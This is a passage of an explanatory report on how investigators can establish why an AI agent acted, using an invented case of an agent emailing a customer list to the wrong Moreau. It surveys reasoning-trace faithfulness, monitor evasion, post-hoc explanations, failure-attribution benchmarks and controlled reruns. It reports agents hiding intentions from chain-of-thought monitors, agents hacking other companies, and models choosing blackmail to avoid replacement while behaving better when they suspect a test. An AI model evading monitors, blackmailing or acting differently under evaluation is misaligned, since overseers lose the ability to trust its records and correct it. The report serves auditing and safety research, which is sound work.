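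Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved which way the causation runs. The wording of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead it honestly to a different answer. However, the researchers found signs of the preference inside the model before it began to reason, which is evidence against this explanation. Either way, each argument about the river looks reasonable by itself, and an investigator normally has only one trace.

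Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test is too strict, because a trace that leaves out a hint may be a compressed account of a much larger computation, and so incomplete but not false. They found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had more room to write. But an incomplete trace can mislead an investigator as much as a false one if it omits the hidden instruction.

### Tasks that cannot be done without reasoning

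In most hint experiments, the model could use the hint without writing anything down because it only had to copy an answer. Defenders of reasoning traces reply that harmful behaviour is often harder, and that a model that needs several steps to carry it out will have to write them somewhere.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced an early test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing early on, the remaining sentences had probably not contributed to it. The test can show that a model wrote its reasoning after settling on an answer, but reasoning that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways.

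In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier hint experiments with hints that took work to use, and report that the models showed that work in their reasoning. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also found in 2025 that models almost always revealed their use of a hint if it was too complicated to use without written reasoning.

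Rein (2026) reports in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that in recent incidents, agents that hacked other companies left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning traces and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. In one case that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Rein says investigators should still treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, because a more capable agent might manipulate them.

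However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even when the model needs its chain of thought to complete the task. The reply also covers only difficult actions. A plan to find the customer list, disguise it and get it past a filter would probably leave traces in the reasoning, but picking the wrong Moreau from two entries might not, since the model could do it in one step.

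Researchers now usually separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect or predict some property of what the model does. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes this distinction its main thesis. If an agent's trace contains "I'll send the list to the address at the outside firm," a monitor could use it to stop the email, but an investigator still couldn't tell from it why the agent preferred that address. High monitorability scores are therefore weaker evidence about an agent's reasons than they may appear.

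Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied what makes a model's reliance on a hint detectable. They compared models that reason in ordinary text with models that do some or all of their reasoning in internal numbers, which nobody can read directly. Monitors' performance depended less on this difference than on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals. An important feature of the task was whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that supports it, as it largely does in a mathematics problem. A choice between two recipients, by contrast, can have many plausible justifications.

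Training can make an agent's reasoning traces less reliable. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that a monitor dislikes, the model can learn to write reasoning that evades the monitor, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The method restored much of the monitorability in models where researchers had deliberately degraded it, and also improved it in other models. An investigator would rarely know which kind of training an agent's model had received.

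### What providers return

The experiments on faithfulness mostly use the model's full reasoning, but an investigator often gets less. The agent runtime can save only what the model's provider sends it:

| Form | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full text | Read it, search it for a suspected cause and compare it with the actions |
| Summary | Read the main steps, but not rely on the wording or on what is missing |
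| Encrypted block | Keep it and ask the provider to decrypt it |

Models with published weights, such as DeepSeek R1, give their full reasoning to anyone who runs them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately returns only summaries for its reasoning models, for safety. It also says that Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but sends other programs only a cryptographically signed block. However, Gruber and Hilgert also found readable summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenClaw's transcripts, and considered them insightful and comprehensive.

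Accounts differ on whether Anthropic makes Claude's raw reasoning available. *Beyond Training* lists a setting that returns it, whereas Gruber and Hilgert write that current Claude models return summaries and encrypted signatures. The two accounts may describe different models or settings. An investigator should check what the provider returned for the model involved on the day of the incident.

A runtime keeps an encrypted block it can't read so that it can send the block back with the next request, which lets the provider restore the model's earlier reasoning. The block may therefore have influenced the email to Moreau, even though the company that sent the email can't read the block. Only the provider can decrypt it, and the provider may be one of the parties at fault.

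A cause may be missing from a summary because the model didn't write it down or because it was dropped when the reasoning was summarized. If the summary of the reasoning behind the email doesn't mention a hidden instruction, the investigator can't tell which of these happened, or whether the instruction had no effect.

### Asking the agent afterwards

When someone asks an agent why it acted, the runtime adds the question to the transcript and runs the model again. The model has no stored memory of its decision, so it generates a new explanation. It works from the same transcript that the investigator could read, sometimes without the original reasoning, and from what it learned in training about how explanations and apologies usually look. The PocketOS "confession" was generated this way.

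The wording of the question can also shape the answer. "Why did you ignore the rule?" implies that the agent noticed the rule and chose to break it, and the agent will tend to answer as if it had. If the company has switched to a newer model since the incident, the explanation will come from a model that did not choose the action.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give a simple example of a model wrongly explaining how it got an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

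Models may still have some access to their own states. When a model processes the transcript again, it recalculates its internal representations of the earlier text, which could contain information that the words do not. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity that represents a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

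In another experiment, Lindsey put a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. The model seems to have checked something about its earlier state before answering, which an outside reader could not do. But it also explained a choice it had not made, much like the participants who defended the wrong photograph.

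Other results are mixed. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using hidden preferences, for example about the features of a flat, and then asked them how much each feature mattered. The models' reports were moderately accurate, and further training improved them. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested models on their knowledge of language and found no sign that a model's reports reflected its own internal knowledge better than a similar model's reports did.

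In 2026, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's insertion test on large open models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. The models could sometimes detect that something had changed but could not reliably identify what. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Such a model might correctly report that something odd had influenced it, then make up what it was.

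None of these experiments tested whether an agent can correctly explain a past action in a long working session. An investigator can still use an explanation to find leads. If the agent writes that it never opened the contact list, the investigator can check that claim against the transcript. The investigator can also show the transcript to an unrelated model and ask it why the agent acted. If both models give the same explanation, the agent's version didn't require any inside knowledge of its own decision. Nisbett and Bellows made the same comparison between participants and outsiders.

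### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation against the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with a problem that closely resembles those in the hint experiments. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4.

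The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation, in which the cosine is 0.8, five times 0.8 is 4, and so the answer is 4. In radians the cosine is actually about 0.755, which gives 3. Because the transcript contains both the suggested answer and an error that produces it, an investigator might suspect that the model worked backwards, but couldn't establish this from the transcript.

To find out, the researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

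1. They trained a second, more interpretable network to imitate parts of the model. It breaks the activations down into features, patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept or operation.
2. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts in which it was most active.
3. They traced which features influenced one another and the output, and drew these connections as a graph.
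4. They strengthened or suppressed selected features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

For the cosine problem, the graph showed a path from the user's suggested answer, 4, to the figure of 0.8. The model had chosen 0.8 because multiplying it by 5 in a later step would give 4. The written steps presented the calculation as leading to 4, but the graph showed that the model had worked backward from it.

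This is unusually good evidence of a reason, but it is far from routine. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People choose the labels, and the interpretable network only approximates the model. The prompts were also short, whereas a working agent's context may contain tens of thousands of tokens, and a single line might have caused the email.

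A probe is a simpler method. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* trained probes on reasoning whose origin was known. It recorded the activations at the last token in every layer of the model, reduced each set to 50 dimensions, fitted a statistical classifier, and tested it on held-out examples. An investigator could quickly run such a probe on a new trace. But a probe shows only that the activations contain information correlated with a label. The model may not have used that information, and the label may not carry over from a laboratory task to office work.

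Agents' logs don't normally contain activations. An investigator with the model's weights could recalculate them by running the stored text through the model again, without generating anything new. This requires the exact context and the full reasoning text, so a missing memory note or an encrypted block would again be an obstacle. Anyone with enough computing power and expertise can attempt it on a model with published weights, but for Claude, GPT or Gemini, an investigator needs the developer's cooperation. *Beyond Training* classes the monitoring of internal activations as still at the research stage.

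Outside investigators are beginning to get more access. In July 2026, METR published a proposal on what questions outside investigators should answer after an incident and what access they might need. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). A company that only uses the agent has no such arrangement.

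### What a developer can rule out

If anyone can rule out a bad motive in an AI agent, it should be the developer, which has the weights, the full reasoning and an enormous number of transcripts. Anthropic attempted something close to this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that severe hidden misalignment (roughly, harmful goals that would show up across many situations) is very unlikely in its models, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. It also acknowledges that it might be wrong, because the models might be more able to act covertly than it believes and might recognise more often that they are being tested.

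METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

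The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions.

A search can miss incidents if it doesn't cover every relevant transcript, as happened in the search for the four hacking incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but the first one failed without any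 deception by a model.

METR and Anthropic were assessing the risk of catastrophe, not the reason for one email, so the review doesn't show how often an investigator would misjudge an ordinary incident. The review is reassuring mainly because an agent may be incapable of a sophisticated plot against its developer, but that doesn't help explain an ordinary incident, since sending a file to the wrong address takes almost no ability. If the developer can't confidently rule out bad motives with all its resources, neither can a customer who has only a summary of the agent's reasoning.

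### The human counterparts

| Evidence about an agent | Nearest counterpart for an employee | Which is usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | What the employee had read, heard and remembered | The agent's, if someone stored it |
| Reasoning trace | Notes and messages written before the act | The agent's is more often available; the employee's is harder to dismiss |
| Later explanation | Interview | The employee's |
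| Measurements inside the model | None in practical use | The agent's, for the few who can make them |

The clearest advantage of auditing an agent rather than an employee is that the agent's context preserves the exact words of any message it received, while a phone call to an employee may leave no record.

Reasoning traces are harder to compare with anything people produce. A trace usually gives an investigator more information than they would have about an employee. But Muneeb Akhter asked his question about clearing logs for a practical purpose, not to explain himself, whereas a reasoning trace is partly a product of training that rewards certain kinds of text. Traces are most useful for explaining complicated plans and least useful for explaining slips, which is broadly true of people's accounts of themselves too.

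Interviews are more useful with employees than with agents, despite the experiments in which people gave false reasons or false confessions. An employee may remember things that no computer recorded. An agent explaining its actions later relies on a transcript that the investigator may already have, and has at best weak and unreliable access to the model's earlier state.

An investigator can also look for an employee's motive outside the incident, such as in bank records or complaints to colleagues. These sources don't exist for an agent. Its developer can test the same model in thousands of other situations, which would be impossible with a person, but the results show what the model tends to do, not why it acted as it did in the incident.

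## Finding the decisive step and running the agent again

An investigator can have a complete log of an agent's session and still not know where the agent went wrong. Suppose `office-assistant` took forty steps on the day it emailed the customer list (details invented). At step 6 it saved a note that confused the two Moreaus, at step 19 it read a supplier's document containing an odd instruction, and at step 31 it skipped a check of the recipient. Any of these could explain the email at step 40. As Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what happened at each step but not which earlier steps each one depended on, so the investigator has to infer the connections.

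### Benchmarks for finding the decisive step

Researchers call finding the decisive step "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. In such a system, agents with different roles work on one task and exchange messages. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team for the specific question, and none of these runs had more than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose runs had up to 130 steps.

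The method under test has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The definition describes an experiment, but the labels came from three experts who read the logs and judged what a correction would have done. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their answers.

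Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for finding the step was right only 14.2 percent of the time. On the short runs, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing. In logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

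Newer methods do much better, partly because they reorganise the log before a model judges it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps reused earlier work, then trace the error back through the graph while checking the original log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs between agents, as well as recurring distinctive numbers and phrases, to select the steps a model should examine closely.

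| Method and model | Correct answer to the task supplied? | Right step, short runs | Right step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 (Bakish and colleagues) | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | 54.8% | 29.3% |

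Part of the improvement comes from better models. Given only the raw log, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4 percent of the short runs.

The decisive step is still hard to find in long runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. Their best method found the exact step in 24.1 percent of them. CoLFA reached 23.6 percent, or 36.2 percent when answers within five steps counted as correct. These tools can suggest where to look first, but an investigator who relied on one to assign blame would often pick the wrong step.

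### Disagreements about the right answer

Some of the errors may reflect disagreement about what the decisive step is. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which the run never recovers. They reject Who&When's label for one run because the system got past the marked mistake by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file agent. They say the run became unrecoverable only after the system later invented a detail about a file.

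Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead attribute a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. In the customer list case, the decisive step under the Who&When definition would be the confused note at step 6, if correcting it would have prevented the email. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues, it would be the skipped check at step 31, provided checking recipients was part of the agent's job. From the same log, the company would therefore repair the agent's memory under the first definition and its checks under the second. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several defensible causes, and that benchmarks with a single right answer make models look worse than they are.

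AgentRx itself is also the name of a diagnostic method. It turns tool descriptions, company policy and the run so far into checks, applies them at each step, and gives any violations to a second model with the evidence. For example, if a shopping agent reports eleven available T-shirt options, one check recounts them from the tool's response. The method helped most on two of the four groups of runs:

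| Source of the runs | Median steps | Right step, model alone | Right step, best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, which diagnoses cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench, a retail customer-service test | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The best version differed between groups, so someone with a new agent would not know in advance which version to choose. A real violation can also mislead the second model. In one Magentic-One run, the second model attributed the failure to a safety filter that had blocked the agent near the end, but the original error was that the agent had treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not.

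Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. But planted errors may be too easy to find. In *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five current models read logs directly and found the right step in 53 to 72 percent of the Who&When Pro runs, compared with 11 to 22 percent of the short runs in the original benchmark.

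*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a likely reason. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning, a simple word classifier identified 95 to 100 percent of the planted errors by scoring each step's reasoning separately, without comparing steps as an investigator would normally have to. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones. Real incidents have no planted errors, so high scores on such tests are weak evidence that a tool would help in an investigation.

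More complete records help an investigator find the decisive step, even when using an automated tool. Chen and colleagues annotated 220 failures from three agent systems and saved both what each component received and what it produced. A model given the full record found the right step in about 30 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent when given only the outputs. The model still missed the step in most cases, and missing evidence is not always the reason for such errors. In one test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a model checking long agent runs had the necessary evidence in view in 74 to 81 percent of the cases it got wrong.

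Human experts also disagree about which step was decisive. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the experts' independent answers had an agreement score of 0.64. This is higher than the score of any group of examiners in Sunde and Dror's study, but just below the minimum Sunde and Dror used.

### Restoring the decision and changing one thing

An investigator can test a suspected cause by restoring the agent's state just before the decision and running it again. Nobody can do this with an employee, who remembers the incident, knows how it ended, and cannot make the same choice a hundred times as if for the first time. For an agent, the test has four steps:

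1. Restore the model, its settings and the exact context it had before the decision.
2. Run the decision many times without changing anything, and count how often the agent repeats the action.
3. Remove or replace the suspected cause and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the decision the same number of times and compare the counts.

The runtime must intercept tool calls during these reruns, or the agent may email the customer list to Moreau again. To rerun a single decision, the runtime only has to record which call the model requests. To continue past that decision, it must return stored or simulated results to the model.

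Step 2 also tests the reconstruction. If the agent never sends the file in 100 unchanged reruns, the original action may have been very rare, but more likely the restored state is missing something.

Developers already use this approach. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. Where it can, the system replays confirmed failures, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If it cannot isolate one cause, it labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown one. This prevents developers from retraining a model to work around a broken tool. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes two related methods. REFLECT applies a fix for each suspected cause and replays the run, while AgenTracer uses replays and planted errors to produce training examples.

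How much replay helps depends on which steps the investigator chooses to test. When Chen and colleagues let an agent rerun the failed systems, its accuracy in finding the decisive step rose from about 30 percent to 33 percent, or roughly six more of the 220 failures. The agent had first used the log to choose which steps to test, so it would normally not have tested a cause it had overlooked there.

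### What the company must have saved

| What to save | Why the rerun needs it | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Another version may choose differently from the same context | The log contains a general name that the provider later points to a newer model |
| Full context, including tool descriptions | One missing memory note can change the choice | The runtime assembles the context and discards it |
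| Tool results | The agent must see the same search results, files and error messages | The log keeps only the names of the tools |
| Settings, such as the amount of randomness and the reasoning effort | They change how likely each action is | Some providers do not let customers set or see them |

Chen and colleagues captured most of this with a small program that ran between the agents and the model and copied every request and response. This required no changes to the agents. They also kept the systems' code and configuration. An ordinary company could do the same, but it would have to start before the incident, and it would be storing customer data that its observability tools may omit on purpose.

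Customers cannot control all of the settings. Bakish and colleagues could choose the amount of randomness for two older models but had to accept the defaults for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. An investigator can still rerun such a model if the defaults have not changed since the incident.

A company may lose access to an agent's model when the provider withdraws it. Testing a successor from the same provider can show whether the company's current agent is vulnerable to the same document, but it is weak evidence of why the old agent sent the file. To test that, the investigator needs the provider to run the old model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as Anthropic exists, which makes such a test possible but does not give customers a right to one. A company that uses a model with published weights can keep its own copy,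 with a hash to show that it is the same model. Other companies can avoid depending on the provider by running the tests before the withdrawal date.

### Why reruns differ

Even with everything restored, the agent may send the file in one rerun and not in the next. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, although they fixed every variable under their control. They name three sources of variation, each of which needs a different remedy:

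- **Sampling.** The software picks each token partly at random. The investigator can run the decision many times and count the outcomes.
- **Changes in the assembled context.** Memory notes and other files may differ slightly between runs. The investigator needs the stored context, because a newly assembled one may not match.
- **Outside services.** A search engine or customer database may return something new. The runtime should replay the stored results and not contact the service again.

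Turning off the random choice should in principle remove the first source, since the software then always takes the most probable token, but in practice the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained the main reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which can depend on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can decide between them. The text may diverge from there, which could change whether an agent emails Moreau.

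The company asked a large Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

This method is useful to a company that runs its own models, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to adopt it. It also does not replace repeated sampling. If the investigator removes a document and a fully repeatable model changes its answer, the cause might be the loss of the document's content or merely the shorter context. Sampling a hundred runs with the document and a hundred without it gives a better idea of how much the document mattered.

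### A worked example

Suppose the investigator suspects the supplier's document from step 19. They restore the context from just before the email and run the decision 100 times with the document and 100 times with a harmless document of similar length in its place. The results below are invented.

| | Agent sends the file | Agent does not send it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious document present | 37 | 63 |
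| Suspicious document replaced | 2 | 98 |

The document raises the rate by 35 percentage points. With the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval for this difference runs from about 25 to 45 points:

```
difference      = 0.37 - 0.02 = 0.35
standard error  = sqrt(0.37 × 0.63/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100)
                ≈ 0.050
95% interval    ≈ 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.050
                ≈ 0.25 to 0.45
```

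This shows what the document does on average. The investigator also wants to know whether it was necessary on the day of the incident, meaning that the agent would not have sent the file without it. Lawyers call this a "but for" cause. The estimate is:

(0.37 − 0.02) / 0.37 ≈ 0.95

If the same day happened 100 times, the agent would send the file on 37 of those days with the document present and on only two without it. Even if both of those two days are among the 37, sending the file on the other 35 depended on the document, and 35 of 37 is about 95 percent.

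The figure needs several assumptions:

- The reruns match the original decision in model, context and settings.
- Replacing the document changed nothing else that mattered.
- The runs are independent, and nothing else is known about the original run that distinguishes it from the other runs in which the agent sent the file.
- The document never stops the agent from sending a file that it would otherwise have sent.

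If only the last assumption is wrong, 95 percent is a minimum, because fewer of the 37 days would then have ended the same way without the document. The assumption matters more when the two rates are close. If the agent had sent the file in 30 of the 100 reruns without the document, the formula would give 19 percent, but without the assumption the true figure could be anywhere from 19 to 100 percent.

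The 95 percent estimate is also imprecise because it depends heavily on the two sends without the document. A standard interval for the ratio of the two rates puts the chance that the document was necessary between about 78 and 99 percent. More reruns would narrow this range.

The result also doesn't make the document the only cause. With the document present, the agent still did not send the file in 63 of the reruns, so the document was far from sufficient. Without permission to email outsiders, the agent would presumably never have sent the file, so that permission was necessary too. The chances for different causes therefore need not add up to 100 percent, and the company still has to decide which causes somebody should have prevented.

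An investigator who tests twenty suspects should expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance. The remedy is to repeat the test for the leading suspect with new reruns. This is usually affordable. At $3 per million input tokens, 200 reruns with a 50,000-token context would cost about $30, plus output.

### Resampling the reasoning

The same method can test the agent's stated reasons. Suppose its reasoning trace contains the sentence "The outside address is the more recent contact." An investigator can cut the trace just before that sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare how often it sends the file in runs where it writes a similar sentence with how often it does so in runs where it writes a different one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this kind of resampling in *Thought Anchors* and found that a few sentences, often about planning or doubts, had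 an outsized effect on what followed.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to agents' decisions in *Thought Branches*. In one test scenario, an agent could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. When its reasoning mentioned self-preservation, resampling those sentences had little effect on whether the agent chose blackmail. An investigator who took the trace at face value would probably have reported the wrong motive.

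Deleting a sentence once may not be a fair test, because the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about the plan were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect on the decision. Sentences the researchers wrote and inserted had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model produced, so an investigator should be cautious about editing a trace by hand.

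They also studied hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Such a hint influenced many sentences slightly, and the effect persisted when they removed the hint but kept the reasoning already written. Reruns may therefore understate the effect of the supplier's document if the investigator removes it but keeps reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. A fair comparison starts before the agent first read the document, so the investigator has to replay more steps and needs more stored results.

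Resampling requires the full reasoning text and a model that can continue from the middle of it. If a provider returns only summaries, a customer can change the context and count the resulting actions, but cannot test individual sentences of the reasoning.

### Tendencies and test awareness

One objection is that reruns measure a tendency, whereas the investigator wants to know what happened on one particular day. In the worked example, the original email might have been one of the roughly two in 37 that the agent would have sent anyway, and no number of reruns can rule this out. If the company had used repeatable inference and saved the random numbers, it could get closer to an answer by reproducing the original choice token by token. But it would still have to estimate what the agent would have done without the document, since that run never took place.

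The objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to employees. An investigator who concludes that an employee would not have sent the file without a fraudster's call relies on the employee's account and general ideas of how people behave, and cannot attach a measured rate to that conclusion. The company also needs to know the agent's tendency to prevent a repeat. It can add a rule about outside recipients, run the same decision another 100 times, and see whether the count falls below 37. The benchmarks rarely go this far. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies would make the runs succeed.

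A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. If an agent behaved this cautiously in reruns, the investigator could wrongly conclude that a document was harmless.

The model cannot distinguish an unchanged rerun of a single decision from the original, because it receives exactly the same text and has no memory of the incident. A rerun can make it suspect a test only if the investigator changes something, for example by leaving a reference to a missing document or having a simulated mail server return an implausible reply. The investigator can reduce this risk by making small, natural replacements and stopping at the first decision, and can check for suspicion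 by searching any available reasoning for remarks about a test. If such remarks appear in only one of the two sets of reruns, the comparison is unreliable.

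## Scoring four records of one incident

Whether an employee or an agent leaves the better record depends heavily on how the company has set up each one. Nian and colleagues define measures for their five audit questions, and an auditor can apply these measures to an employee's records as well as an agent's.

### The measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Action coverage | Relevant actions in the record ÷ relevant actions that took place |
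| Record fidelity | Required fields recovered ÷ required fields, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | Phases visible in the record ÷ phases that took place |
| Share of decidable rules | Rules an auditor can decide from the record ÷ rules that apply |
| Completeness of attribution | Actions with a full chain of responsibility ÷ relevant actions that took place |
| Integrity level | 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed |

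The company decides which actions are relevant and which fields an auditor needs to reconstruct each one. A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind, such as approvals or retries. A chain of responsibility with even one missing link gets no credit.

Coverage and fidelity measure different failures. If a log lists every tool call but omits the arguments, its coverage is 1 and its fidelity is close to 0. Fidelity doesn't count missing actions, so a log with one perfect entry and a hundred missing actions has a fidelity of 1. Lifecycle coverage doesn't account for the size of a missing phase, which may contain one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore add "gap burden", the total number of steps or amount of time in the missing phases.

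### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Nian and colleagues also prove that if any field an auditor needs to check a rule is missing from every entry that could be relevant to the rule, the verdict is ⊥, their symbol for "undecidable". This follows because the auditor can reach a verdict only if the entries together contain every needed field.

They concede that this is not a deep result, but it explains why logging more events cannot make up for a missing approval field.

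Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ran into this problem with real agent records. They used a program to check recorded runs from three collections of agent security tests against rules about the order and timing of events. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs from one collection, and in 1.2 and 0.4 percent of the runs from the other two. None of the collections had real timestamps, so the program could not determine whether any run followed a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent." Without approvals, it could do little more than flag risky types of action, and in the collection with no approvals it flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

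To have approvals on record, a company needs both a field for them and a point in the work at which someone gives them. In the collection with no approvals, the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In a customer-service test whose policy requires confirmation, 52.5 percent of runs included a user's permission before the agent changed any data.

### Eight actions and four records

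In this invented incident, Keller, the sales manager, asks for help with the morning's mail. In one message, someone asks for the list of customers whose contracts are due for renewal. Whoever handles the mail exports the list and tries to email it to Moreau, but the mail filter blocks the file because it contains bank details. After a correction and Keller's approval, the list goes to the Moreau at an outside firm, who should not have received it.

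Each of the eight actions has six required fields:

- time
- actor
- operation, such as a search or an export
- target, meaning the file, record or address concerned
- outcome, meaning whether the action worked and what came back
- authority, meaning the request or approval behind the action

The rule that Tarleton State University reproduces from the NIST catalogue also has six items, but authority is not one of them.

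Each of the four setups leaves a different record. In two, an employee handles the mail, once with ordinary logs and once under full user activity monitoring. In another, an agent uses narrow typed tools and has its own identity. In the last, an agent uses a shell and a browser through Keller's account, and nobody keeps its session transcript. The table lists what is missing from each record.

| Action | Employee, ordinary logs | Employee, full monitoring | Agent, typed tools | Agent, shell and browser |
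|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the message | Whole action | Authority | Outcome | Whole action |
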